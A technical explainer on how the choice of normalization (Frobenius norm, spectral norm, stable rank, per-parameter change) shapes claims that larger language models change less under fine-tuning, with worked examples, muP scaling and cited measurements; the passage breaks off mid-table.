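# Do larger language models really change less under fine-tuning? How the choice of normalization shapes the answer

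## What does it mean to say that a larger model changes less?

A neural network is first trained on a large and general body of data, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is a much shorter stage that follows, in which a developer gives the network a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs fit those examples better. Researchers who compare networks before and after fine-tuning often report that larger ones change less. Some conclude that a large network already has the abilities the new task requires and that fine-tuning only activates them. Whether that conclusion follows depends on which quantity they measured and what they divided it by.

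Modern language models turn each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of similar blocks. The number of entries in a vector is the model's width, written n, and the number of blocks is its depth. Each block multiplies the vectors by several weight matrices, which are tables of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Width sets the side length of most of these matrices. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020), an early study of fine-tuning distances, examined a model of width 768, whose attention matrices measure 768 by 768 and hold 589,824 weights each. Doubling the width would quadruple that count.

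The update, ΔW, is the fine-tuned matrix minus the pretrained matrix W. It has as many entries as W, so comparing how much two models changed means reducing each update to a single number, and there are many ways to do that.

### The measures, on one small matrix

Suppose a pretrained matrix W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), and its update ΔW has rows (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.4). The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is 5 for W and 0.5 for ΔW. The spectral norm, or largest singular value, is the largest factor by which a matrix can multiply a vector's length. W multiplies the length of (0, 1) by 4 and no vector's length by more, so its spectral norm is 4. ΔW maps (0, 1) to (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and maps (1, 0) to zero, so its spectral norm is 0.5.

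| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Frobenius change | Frobenius norm of ΔW divided by that of W | 0.5 / 5 = 0.10 |
| Relative spectral change | Spectral norm of ΔW divided by that of W | 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 |
| Stable rank of the update | Squared Frobenius norm divided by squared spectral norm | 0.25 / 0.25 = 1 |
| Per-parameter change | Root-mean-square size of the entries of ΔW | √(0.25 / 4) = 0.25 |
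| Share of weights untouched | Entries of ΔW equal to zero, or below a threshold | 2 of 4 = 50% |
| Relative feature change, input (0, 1) | Length of the change in the layer's output divided by the output's length before | 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 |
| Relative feature change, input (1, 1) | As above | 0.5 / 5 = 0.10 |
| Relative feature change, input (1, 0) | As above | 0 / 3 = 0 |

A layer's output vector holds its features. The same update changes them by an eighth, by a tenth or not at all, depending on the input. Alignment is how strongly an update acts on the directions of the layer's actual inputs. If every input pointed along (1, 0), this update would have no effect, however large its norm. In a full network, fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, which shifts the layer's input. Feature change measured on real text includes that shift.

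Stable rank is low when a few directions dominate a matrix. An update with 0.354 in both diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere has the same Frobenius norm as ΔW, but its spectral norm is 0.354 and its stable rank is 2, because it acts equally in two directions. Both updates have a relative Frobenius change of 0.10. A low stable rank is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports stable rank as a fraction of its highest possible value, finding 0.077 for the difference between two unrelated models, 0.080 for a real fine-tuning update, and 0.336 for random noise.

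Shares and averages computed weight by weight have their own problems. *TopoTuner* (2026) counts a weight as changed when it moves by more than one millionth. It also averages each weight's change divided by its starting value. That average is undefined in the example above, because one of the weights that moved started at zero, and in a real model, weights near zero can dominate it. After full fine-tuning on the same set of school mathematics problems, the changed share was 14.6% in Qwen3-8B-Base, 27.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 31.5% in Mistral-7B-v0.3. These models are nearly the same size, so the changed share can differ twofold for reasons other than scale.

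### Reusing a mechanism, or building a new one

A mechanism, or circuit, is a group of components inside the network that together produce some behaviour. *TuCo* (2025) idealizes the pretrained model as a set of circuits, each of which adds its output to the running vector, and fine-tuning as the addition of new circuits. The contribution of fine-tuning at a layer is then the fine-tuned layer's output minus what the pretrained layer would have produced from the same input. Real fine-tuning can also strengthen or rewire the old circuits. Mechanism reuse means that the fine-tuned behaviour comes from components that already played the same causal role in the pretrained model. Because this is a causal claim, testing it requires disabling or replacing components and observing how the behaviour changes.

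Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, ran such an experiment on Llama-7B. The task was to read a list of objects in boxes and then name the object in a given box. They found 72 attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) that on their own matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. They then kept only those heads active in versions of the model that other training had made better at the task. In one version, fine-tuned on arithmetic, the full model scored 82% and the original heads alone scored 72%, or 88% of the full model's accuracy. Random sets of 72 heads scored about 1%. A new search in the two arithmetic-tuned models found sets of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

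The fine-tuned model therefore relied mostly on the old mechanism, but fine-tuning had also added to it. The degree of reuse varies, and in other cases the additions matter more. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) finds that new circuits emerge after fine-tuning, mostly through changed connections between components.

### Three claims and the steps between them

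"A larger model changes less" can mean three things. The weight claim is that the weight change from fine-tuning, ΔW, is smaller in the larger model by some measure. We can test this by comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning. The output claim is that the larger model's features or predictions change less on the same inputs. Testing this requires running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. The mechanism claim is that more of the larger model's fine-tuned behaviour relies on components that did the same work before fine-tuning. Testing this requires interventions.

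Inferring changes in a model's mechanisms from changes in its weights requires an assumption at each step. Suppose a small model shows a relative Frobenius change of 0.04 and a large one 0.02. Concluding that the large model moved less assumes that the ratio means the same thing at both sizes. That assumption fails if the ratio falls with width for purely arithmetic reasons, as can happen with several norm-based measures.

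Inferring output change from weight change assumes that a unit of weight change has the same effect in both models. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how widely that effect varies, using a ratio called leverage. An update's leverage is how strongly it shifts the model's next-word probabilities, divided by the average for random updates of the same size in the same model. Stretches of pretraining moved the weights by more than a third of their norm, with a leverage just under 1, about the same as random updates. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, moved them by about 0.15 of their norm, with a leverage of about 5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, moved them by a thousandth of their norm or less, with a leverage between 378 and 22,570.

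Shiromani also trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same recipe. At equal relative displacement, supervised updates had 4 to 6 times as much leverage in the 7B model as in the 0.5B model, and DPO updates had 1.1 to 2.7 times as much. These figures come from one run per setting at 7B, and leverage is measured against each model's own random updates, so they do not establish that the larger model's outputs moved more in absolute terms. They are still evidence against assuming that equal relative weight changes have equal effects. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reports similar evidence within single models. It trained selected subsets of parameters in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B to 7B, and random subsets for comparison. Training the random subsets moved their weights by a similar amount but hardly changed the models' top predictions.

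Weight distance can also overstate how much a model has changed. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, multiplied the channels entering a layer by arbitrary factors and divided the matching columns of the next matrices by the same factors. The two operations cancel, so the network computes the same function as before, but the relative Frobenius change in the attention matrices rose by a factor of 7 to 23.

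The last step, from outputs to mechanisms, assumes that a small overall change cannot hide a replaced part and that a large one implies new parts. The box-tracking result counts against the second assumption, since accuracy rose by 16 percentage points while the old heads still carried out most of the task. On the first, *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) offers a suggestive comparison. It lists the 200 neurons most involved in a task before and after instruction tuning. On average over three tasks, the two lists shared 14.2% of their neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 18.3% in Qwen2.5-3B. For the same two pairs of models, Wang measured a relative Frobenius change of 0.156 for Llama and 0.011 for Qwen. The weight change was about fourteen times larger in the Llama model, yet the turnover of neurons was almost the same. The weight measure was therefore a poor guide to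 the neuron lists here, although two models from different families are weak evidence and some of the turnover may only reflect an unstable ranking.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, likewise found that fine-tuning reorganizes the connections behind a model's preference for "us" over "them" in models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3 8B.

### Who draws the inference, and from which number

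The claim about weights is older than today's large models. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* measured the distance between weights in two ways, as the sum of absolute differences and as the angle between weight vectors. It found that fine-tuned matrices are far closer to their pretrained versions than two random initializations are to each other. It also found that the distance grew with the number of training steps, and fine-tuning takes few steps.

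*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually changes each parameter by no more than 0.002, compared with about 0.03 for continued pretraining. It also finds that models tolerate the random deletion of most of the update, and that larger models tolerate it better. From these results and a related deletion test, the paper concludes that "SFT primarily unlocks the abilities of pre-trained LMs, rather than introducing new capabilities." This conclusion is about where abilities come from, whereas the results measure the size and redundancy of updates. *Exploring the Impact of Model Scaling on Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) instead counts tunable parameters and finds that larger models need fewer of them to match full fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to an earlier finding that the adaptation of a larger model can be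 described with fewer independent numbers.

Other papers infer how a model adapts from where its weights changed. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) computed the norm of the update for each of 435 components. The updates were largest in the word embeddings, the output matrix and some middle-to-late layers, and the paper took this pattern to suggest three mechanisms of adaptation, one for each location.

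In a more cautious study, *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) examined whether image and satellite-data models reuse their pretrained representations. Besides relative Frobenius change, they measured how well the strongest directions of each matrix are preserved during fine-tuning and how many directions the update occupies. Random updates of the same norm left the strongest directions far more intact than fine-tuning did, so the norm alone could not have shown whether the models reused their representations. They interpret all three measures together with task performance, since well-preserved weights may only mean that the model has not adapted enough.

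The same ambiguity appears in pretraining. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, studied the Pythia family, whose models were all trained on identical data in the same order. It found that the singular directions of the weight matrices were more stable across checkpoints in larger models. It offered two possible explanations, that larger models form coherent representations earlier or that they simply stay closer to their starting weights.

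### Comparisons across sizes

Wang provides the fullest recent comparison of update sizes across model sizes, averaging the relative Frobenius change over the matrices of each block for eight pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models. Within Qwen2.5, the mean is 0.045 at 0.5B, 0.011 at 3B and 0.015 at 7B. The 0.5B model changes most, but the 7B model changes slightly more than the 3B model. The 7B model also has fewer blocks than the 3B model (28 versus 36), so parameter count is an imperfect proxy for either width or depth. In the Llama 3.2 release, the mean falls from 0.156 at 1B to 0.110 at 3B. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different release, has a mean of 0.045.

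Differences between models of the same size are larger than these. The value for Mistral's 7B model fell from 0.140 in version 0.1 to 0.006 in version 0.3, a factor of 23, and the value for Google's 2B Gemma models fell from 0.610 to 0.049 between generations. An appendix table in the same paper gives 0.016 for Mistral version 0.3, although its caption describes the same quantity. That discrepancy is nearly as large as the threefold gap between Qwen's 0.5B and 7B models. Wang warns that differences in architecture and data confound the trend with size and calls for controlled studies.

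Few such studies appear to exist. Shiromani's training runs come closest, since they apply one recipe to two sizes, but they address the effect of an update at a given displacement. For outputs, *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the predictions of 66 fine-tuned models with those of their base models and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text, against 0.95 for random pairs of the same model type. Because this median combines different sizes and recipes, it gives a scale for output changes but doesn't test whether they are smaller in larger models.

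### The reference case of equal change

Comparing models of different sizes requires knowing what value a measure would take at each size if all the models changed equally, meaning that their features changed by the same relative amount on the same inputs. For many measures, this reference value scales as a power of width, and the expected exponent is that power. A measure with an expected exponent of 0 stays level as width grows. One with an expected exponent of −1 halves each time the width doubles, even though the relative feature change is the same.

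One measure that Turkoglu and colleagues use divides the effective number of directions in an update by the smaller side of the matrix. If a task needs 40 equally strong directions at every model size, the measure is 40/800 = 0.05 for a matrix of side 800 and 40/1600 = 0.025 for one of side 1600. The expected exponent in the side length is therefore −1, and someone who looked only at the ratio would report that the larger model adapts half as broadly.

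The same reasoning applies to the earlier drop from 0.04 to 0.02. If the larger model is four times as wide, the observed exponent is log(0.02/0.04) divided by log 4, or −0.5. If the expected exponent is 0, the larger model's features moved less, provided that the measure otherwise tracks feature change. If it is −0.5, equal change would produce the whole drop. If it is −1, equal change would have given 0.01, so the larger model moved about twice as much as the reference case, even though its raw value is lower than the smaller model's. This correction accounts only for width. Two models can also show different values because they differ in learning rate, number of training steps, pretraining recipe or storage precision.

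## Why can relative weight change fall with width when features change just as much?

The expected exponent of −0.5 in the last example arises because the Frobenius norms of a weight matrix and its fine-tuning update can grow at different rates with width. Weight matrices start out random, and a random matrix acts about equally in a large share of all possible directions. Widening it adds directions, so its norm grows. A fine-tuning update may act mainly in a few directions. If their number stays the same as the model gets wider, the update's norm need not grow, and relative Frobenius change falls even though the layer's features change by the same amount.

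Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) worked out this arithmetic in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* while studying how to set initial weights and learning rates in very wide networks. They argue that an update's size should be measured by its spectral norm, because that norm tracks the update's effect on the features.

### How the norms convert

An n-by-n matrix whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ has a Frobenius norm close to σn, because its n² entries have an average square of σ². Its spectral norm is close to 2σ√n, a standard result of random matrix theory. The ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm is therefore about √n/2, and the stable rank, the square of that ratio, is about n/4. If the spectral norm is of order 1, the Frobenius norm must be of order √n.

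Altaf's *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* subtracted one random initialization of Qwen2.5-0.5B from another. For the 896-by-896 attention matrices, the difference had a stable rank of about 0.25 of the maximum, as the formula predicts.

An update has a different structure. When a network trains on a single example, the change to the weight in row i and column j is proportional to the error signal for output i times the value of input j. Every row of the update is therefore a multiple of the same input vector, so the update has rank one. It scales that input by its full spectral norm and maps every perpendicular vector to zero. A rank-one matrix has equal Frobenius and spectral norms, so if the spectral norm is 1, the Frobenius norm is also 1 at any width. The squares of the n² entries then sum to 1, which makes the root-mean-square entry 1/n.

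In real training, each gradient step averages over many examples, which adds directions to the update. Yang and colleagues measured how many in small image-classifying networks of width 300. The stable rank of a single gradient step stayed below 10, out of a possible 300, even for large batches, likely because the layer's inputs and error signals also had low stable rank. They also prove that the ratio between an update's two norms stays bounded as width grows, for transformers as well as simpler networks. The proof covers Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, and other optimizers that process each entry of the gradient separately.

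The conversions below leave out constant factors. The last two rows cover rectangular matrices with m outputs and k inputs, which keep features at a steady size when their spectral norm is √(m/k).

| Matrix | Shape | Stable rank | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Root-mean-square entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | n × n | n | 1 | √n | 1/√n |
| Update | n × n | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/n |
| Random weights | m × k | min(m, k) | √(m/k) | √(min(m, k) · m/k) | √min(m, k) / k |
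| Update | m × k | 1 | √(m/k) | √(m/k) | 1/k |

For square matrices, the relative Frobenius change is 1/√n and the per-parameter change is 1/n. For rectangular matrices, the relative Frobenius change falls as one over the square root of the smaller side, so it may not fall if one side stays fixed as the model widens. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, the key and value matrices of the attention heads are only 128 by 896, so the relative change depends on the side of length 128.

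### Equal feature change at three widths

Suppose three models have widths n of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384. In each, a random square matrix has a spectral norm of 2, and fine-tuning adds an update with a spectral norm of 0.2 and a stable rank of 4. A spectral norm of 2 means the matrix entries have standard deviation σ = 1/√n, so the Frobenius norms of the three matrices are 32, 64 and 128. The update's Frobenius norm is 0.2 × √4 = 0.4 in all three models.

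| Width | Relative spectral change | Relative Frobenius change | Per-parameter change | Feature change, input along the update's top direction | Feature change, random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.1 | 1.25% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% | 1.25% |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 0.63% | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 20% | 0.63% |
| 16,384 | 0.1 | 0.31% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 20% | 0.31% |

The widest model has a quarter of the narrowest one's relative Frobenius change and a sixteenth of its per-parameter change. On an input that lies along the update's strongest direction, the features change by a fifth in all three. (The figure is 20% and not 10% because a random matrix stretches a typical vector by only half its spectral norm.)

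The last column matches the relative Frobenius change exactly, as it would for any two matrices. If the entries of an input are independent random numbers of equal variance, the average squared length of a matrix's output is proportional to the matrix's squared Frobenius norm. The relative Frobenius change is therefore the root-mean-square feature change that a layer would have if its inputs were noise. As a model widens, a random input is less likely to point along one of the few directions in which the update acts.

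Training builds the update from real inputs, so they align with it better than random noise would. After a step on one example, that example's input vector lies exactly along the direction in which the update acts. In the width-300 networks, the average alignment between a step and the inputs of its own batch did not decay substantially as the batch grew. The argument is weaker for text unlike the fine-tuning data, because its inputs may not lie along the directions in which the update acts. A comparison of feature change on such text could therefore be closer to the last column of the table than to the one before it.

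Yang and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks of widths from 16 to 4,096 to tell airplanes from automobiles in 200 small images. They scaled the learning rates by the maximal update parametrization (muP), a rule meant to keep feature change independent of width. As width grew, the relative change over all of training stayed roughly level for the features and for the weights measured in the spectral norm, but it fell for the weights measured in the Frobenius norm. They conclude that the familiar claim that the weights of very wide networks don't move depends on the metric.

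Their theory strictly applies only when the number of training steps is small relative to the width, but these runs took 10,000 steps, more than any of the widths. The authors were surprised at how well the predictions held. The networks also started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from weights shaped by a long pretraining run.

### An exact identity

The example relied on a random pretrained matrix and an update of constant stable rank. Neither assumption is needed to relate the two ratios. Rearranging the definition of stable rank gives, for any matrix A,

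Frobenius norm of A = spectral norm of A × √(stable rank of A).

Writing this once for the update and once for the pretrained matrix, and dividing the first equation by the second, gives

**relative Frobenius change = relative spectral change × √(stable rank of ΔW / stable rank of W).**

This holds for every pair of nonzero matrices. The two-by-two matrices used earlier to define the measures give a quick check. W has stable rank 25/16, the update has stable rank 1, and the relative spectral change is 0.125. The square root of the update's stable rank divided by W's is 0.8, and 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10, which is the relative Frobenius change in that table.

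The square root is the factor that converts relative spectral change into relative Frobenius change. If relative spectral change is the same at every width, relative Frobenius change falls with width exactly when this factor does. If the update's stable rank grows as n to the power a, and the pretrained matrix's as n to the power b, the factor is expected to scale as n to the power (a − b)/2. The theory for very wide networks sets a = 0 and b = 1, which gives an exponent of −1/2.

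### When the fall disappears

If the update in the three-width example has a stable rank of 0.1n (about 102, 410 and 1,638) instead of 4, its Frobenius norm becomes 0.2 × √(0.1n), or 2.0, 4.0 and 8.1. Dividing by the pretrained weights' norms of 32, 64 and 128 gives a relative Frobenius change of 6.3% at all three widths, because both norms now grow as √n. The per-parameter change still falls, from 2.0 × 10⁻³ to 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, because individual pretrained weights are smaller in wider models.

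Some training methods push updates toward this case by design. The optimizer Muon replaces each step with a nearly orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all about equal. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) gives the Frobenius norm of such a step, before scaling by the learning rate, as the square root of the matrix's smaller side. The step's spectral norm is 1, so its stable rank is as high as the matrix's shape allows. If the weights are a random n × n matrix with stable rank n/4, a single Muon step has a relative Frobenius change twice its relative spectral change at every width. Over many steps, the total update could still become concentrated in fewer directions, because steps can partly cancel or reinforce one another.

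With Adam, the number of directions in the total update depends on the training run. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) tracked the change in products of attention matrices during training on images and text. The stable rank of that change rose gradually but stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. Many steps on varied data can keep adding directions, so the bound for very wide networks may be of little use for a fine-tuning run of thousands of steps on a model only about a thousand entries wide.

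Some evidence also suggests a mixture of the two cases. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) split each training step into the few directions that lower the model's error most and all the rest. The leading directions reduced error by about the same amount at every width, while the reduction from the rest increased with width. If the strength of the updates follows the same pattern, each update would combine a fixed group of strong directions with a tail of weaker ones that grows with width, and the stable rank would rise more slowly than width. The paper does not make this extrapolation from error reductions to norms.

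The pretrained matrix is also less simple than the theory assumes. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, trained Llama-style models with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In long runs, the shrinking and the updates balance. The typical size of an entry then depends on the training settings and not on width, so the Frobenius norm grows in proportion to n. The spectral norm grew as about n to the power 0.75. The stable rank therefore grows as n²/n^1.5, or √n, which is much slower than in a random matrix.

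| Stable rank of the update | Stable rank of the pretrained matrix | Expected exponent of relative Frobenius change | Effect of going from width 1,024 to 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Proportional to n | −1/2 | Falls by a factor of 4 |
| Constant | Proportional to √n | −1/4 | Falls by a factor of 2 |
| Proportional to √n | Proportional to √n | 0 | No change |
| Proportional to n | Proportional to n | 0 | No change |
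| Proportional to n | Proportional to √n | +1/4 | Rises by a factor of 2 |

Every row assumes the same relative spectral change at both widths. So with real pretrained weights, relative weight change could fall, stay level or even rise with width when relative spectral change is equal.

The pretraining optimizer also matters. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the query, key and value matrices of a small language model had a notably higher stable rank after pretraining with Muon than with Adam. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) found the same for query and key matrices, which Muon kept two to three times flatter, but saw no difference in the value matrices. It also found that the stable rank of query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training, while the stable rank of the matrices that write each block's output kept rising for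 most of the run. Training the larger models in a family for longer, or with another optimizer, could therefore change the conversion factor without any difference in fine-tuning.

### Stable ranks in two fine-tuned models

Altaf's measurements illustrate the factor in two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. He fine-tuned everything except the embeddings, with a separate run of each model on each of four kinds of text: 10,000 instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with each document's words shuffled. For each model, the four runs used the same optimizer settings and made three passes over almost the same number of tokens (word pieces), about 1.75 million for Qwen and 1.9 million for SmolLM2. He kept the weights in 32-bit precision so that rounding would not erase small changes.

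He then computed the stable rank of the update to every attention and feed-forward matrix, divided it by the highest rank the matrix's shape allows, and averaged the results over matrices. Applying the identity to those averages gives a rough conversion factor for each run.

| Matrix | Qwen2.5-0.5B: stable rank | Factor | SmolLM2-360M: stable rank | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matrices | 0.436 | – | 0.354 | – |
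| Pretrained weights | 0.178 | – | 0.140 | – |
| Update, instructions | 0.097 | 0.74 | 0.025 | 0.42 |
| Update, Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.72 | 0.020 | 0.38 |
| Update, code | 0.094 | 0.73 | 0.034 | 0.49 |
| Update, shuffled words | 0.042 | 0.49 | 0.009 | 0.25 |

For the instruction runs, the factors are √(0.097/0.178) = 0.74 and √(0.025/0.140) = 0.42. They are approximate because the square root of a ratio of averages is not the average of the separate square roots. As the theory predicts, updates are on average more concentrated than the weights they change, so relative Frobenius change is smaller than relative spectral change.

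However, the gap is much narrower than in the three-width example. An update of stable rank 4 on a random matrix of width 896 would have a factor of 0.13. The pretrained weights have less than half the stable rank of random matrices, and the updates occupy far more than four directions. Even in Qwen's query matrices, where updates are relatively concentrated, a fraction of 0.032 corresponds to a stable rank of about 29.

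The two models have nearly the same width, 896 and 960, so width cannot explain why one factor is almost twice the other. The factor also depends on the data, falling by a third in Qwen and by two fifths in SmolLM2 when shuffled text replaced instructions. Repeating the instruction, Wikipedia and code runs with a new seed and a new sample of data moved the stable ranks by no more than 0.0014, so random variation between runs is a minor concern here.

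The factor also varies widely between types of matrix, which averages hide. For the instruction run on Qwen, it is about 0.55 in the key matrices and in the feed-forward "up" projection. In the "down" projection, which ends each feed-forward block, the update and the weights have almost the same stable rank (0.139 and 0.135) and the factor is 1.01, so the two measures of relative change nearly agree.

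Training for longer raised the stable rank from 0.094 to 0.114 in Qwen and from 0.034 to 0.042 in SmolLM2. Altaf ran the code experiment twice on each model, once for about 700 steps and once for about 1,800 steps with two and a half times as much text. If a larger model were trained for fewer steps than a smaller one, its update would therefore tend to be more concentrated, even if width had no effect.

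### Released models of different sizes

These experiments cover one size per family, so they can't show how the update's stable rank changes with width. The best test would be to fine-tune several sizes of one family with one recipe. The nearest substitute is Altaf's analysis of released models, in which he subtracted the base model from the developer's instruction-tuned version. The widths below come from the models' published configurations. The fourth column shows what the stable-rank fraction would be if the stable rank stayed the same as in the family's smallest model, so that the fraction fell in inverse proportion to width.

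| Model | Width | Stable rank of the update, as a fraction | Fraction if the stable rank did not grow | Relative Frobenius change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 8.1% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 960 | 0.039 | 0.052 | 7.6% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 2,048 | 0.075 | 0.024 | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.082 | 0.031 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 7.8% |
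| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.051 | 0.163 | 1.2% |

A constant stable rank fits these models poorly. The fraction is three times what a constant stable rank would give in SmolLM2-1.7B, and 2.6 times in Qwen3-8B. The stable rank isn't strictly proportional to width either, since that would keep the fraction constant within each family. Between the two Qwen3 models, the stable rank grows as roughly the 0.7 power of width. In SmolLM2, the fraction falls by half from the smallest model to the middle one and then nearly doubles. In Qwen2.5, the fraction drops far more steeply than it would with a constant stable rank, but the 1.5B update is tiny and 14% of its entries are exactly zero, a sign that rounding in storage removed part of it.

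Seven models in three families are too few to determine the exponent. The Qwen3 exponent is untested because it comes from only two models, and a power law can fit any two points. The only family with three sizes does not follow a power law. Differences in training could easily account for the pattern. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has a width of 896, the update's stable-rank fraction is 0.097 in Altaf's instruction run, 0.194 in the developer's specialized coding model and 0.280 in the developer's instruction-tuned release. This nearly threefold range at one width is larger than the factor of 1.5 between Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B.

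The table does show that relative Frobenius change can be a poor way to compare two particular models. It is almost the same for SmolLM2-360M (7.6%) and Qwen2.5-0.5B (7.8%). These are also the two base models for which Altaf reports the stable rank of the pretrained weights, so we can use the identity to estimate their relative spectral change. The conversion factors, √(0.039/0.140) = 0.53 for SmolLM2 and √(0.280/0.178) = 1.25 for Qwen2.5, imply relative spectral changes of about 14% and 6%. By that measure, the SmolLM2 model changed more than twice as much.

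The same calculation for Qwen3 depends on the stable rank of the pretrained weights, which the comparison of the two releases does not include. Relative Frobenius change fell by a third from the 0.6B model to the 8B model. If the pretrained stable rank grows in proportion to width, as in random matrices, the greater concentration of the larger model's update accounts for about half of that fall on a logarithmic scale, and the relative spectral change would be 19% lower in the 8B model. If the pretrained stable rank instead grows as √n, as the results of Fan and colleagues imply, equal relative spectral change would have raised the relative Frobenius change, and the 8B model's relative spectral change would be about 43% lower. The 8B model changed less under both assumptions.

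Shiromani's comparison of Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B and 7B provides a less direct test. Leverage compares an update with random updates of the same Frobenius norm, so it depends on how concentrated the update is. In a single matrix of width n, an update of stable rank r whose top direction lies along the layer's input moves the output √(n/r) times as far as such a random update, up to constant factors. Shiromani computes leverage from a divergence between predictions that grows with the square of the output change, so leverage should scale as n/r. The 7B model is four times as wide (3,584 against 896), so its leverage should be four times as high if r is constant, or the same if r grows in proportion to width.

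The measured ratio for supervised fine-tuning, 4 to 6, is close to the prediction for a constant stable rank, and the ratio for DPO, 1.1 to 2.7, lies between the two predictions. Shiromani ran each 7B setting only once and did not design the experiment to test stable rank. Leverage also depends on how sensitive each model's predictions are to changes in different layers. The supervised result still favours the case in which relative Frobenius change understates how much a wider model's outputs move, and it comes from a controlled comparison, which is not possible with the released models.

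## Does muP make weight change shrink with width by design?

The maximal update parametrization (muP) by design makes relative weight change shrink with width in the square matrices that hold most of a language model's weights. It scales learning rates so that training adds an update of the same spectral norm at every width. In the theory for very wide networks described above, relative Frobenius change then falls as 1/√n even though the features change equally. The ratio also falls under an older scaling rule that leaves the features of a very wide network almost unchanged, so it can fall whether or not the features change much.

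### What a parameterization fixes

A parameterization is a rule that sets certain quantities in a network as powers of its width. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) defines it through three quantities for each layer. These are the variance of the layer's initial weights, a multiplier that scales the layer's output and stays fixed during training, and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

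In the standard parameterization, hidden weights start with variance 1/n and have a multiplier of 1. Developers traditionally use it with one learning rate for the whole network. The neural tangent parameterization starts the weights with variance 1 and multiplies them by 1/√n. muP uses the same initial variance and multiplier for hidden layers as the standard parameterization, but starts the output layer smaller.

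The table shows how each quantity scales with width under the Adam optimizer. The learning rates are the largest that Everett and colleagues derive for stable training when updates align fully with the inputs. The last two columns include the multiplier, so they show the effective weights and steps.

| Parameterization | Layer | Initial standard deviation | Multiplier | Learning rate | Effective starting weight | Effective step |
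|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Hidden | 1/√n | 1 | 1/n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Standard | Output | 1/√n | 1 | 1/n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Neural tangent | Hidden | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Neural tangent | Output | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| muP | Hidden | 1/√n | 1 | 1/n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| muP | Output | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n |

With these learning rates, the hidden layers are effectively the same under all three rules. The only remaining difference is that the output layer starts √n times smaller in muP.

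### Why Adam needs a learning rate of 1/n

Adam divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its typical size, so each weight moves by about the learning rate, η, at every step, regardless of the gradient's size. The step changes output feature i by the sum of ΔW_ij x_j over all n inputs j, and the size of that sum depends on whether its terms have the same sign.

After a step on one training example, the signs in each row of ΔW either all match the signs of that example's inputs or are all opposite. When the same input passes through the layer again, all n terms in the sum have the same sign and add up to about ηn, which is full alignment. If the next input is unrelated to the training example, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about η√n.

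Suppose inputs and features have entries of about 1 and the learning rate η is 10⁻⁴. At width 1,024, the step changes a feature by about 0.10 on an aligned input and 0.003 on an unrelated one. At width 16,384, the same learning rate gives changes of about 1.6 and 0.013, so the aligned change is larger than the feature itself. To bring it back to 0.10, the developer must follow the 1/n rule and divide the learning rate by 16, the factor by which the width grew. If no inputs were aligned, the 1/√n rule, which divides the learning rate by 4, would be enough.

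A step with n² entries of size η has Frobenius norm ηn, and starting weights with standard deviation 1/√n have Frobenius norm √n, so the relative Frobenius change is η√n.

| Learning rate | Relative Frobenius change per step | Feature change, aligned input | Feature change, unrelated input |
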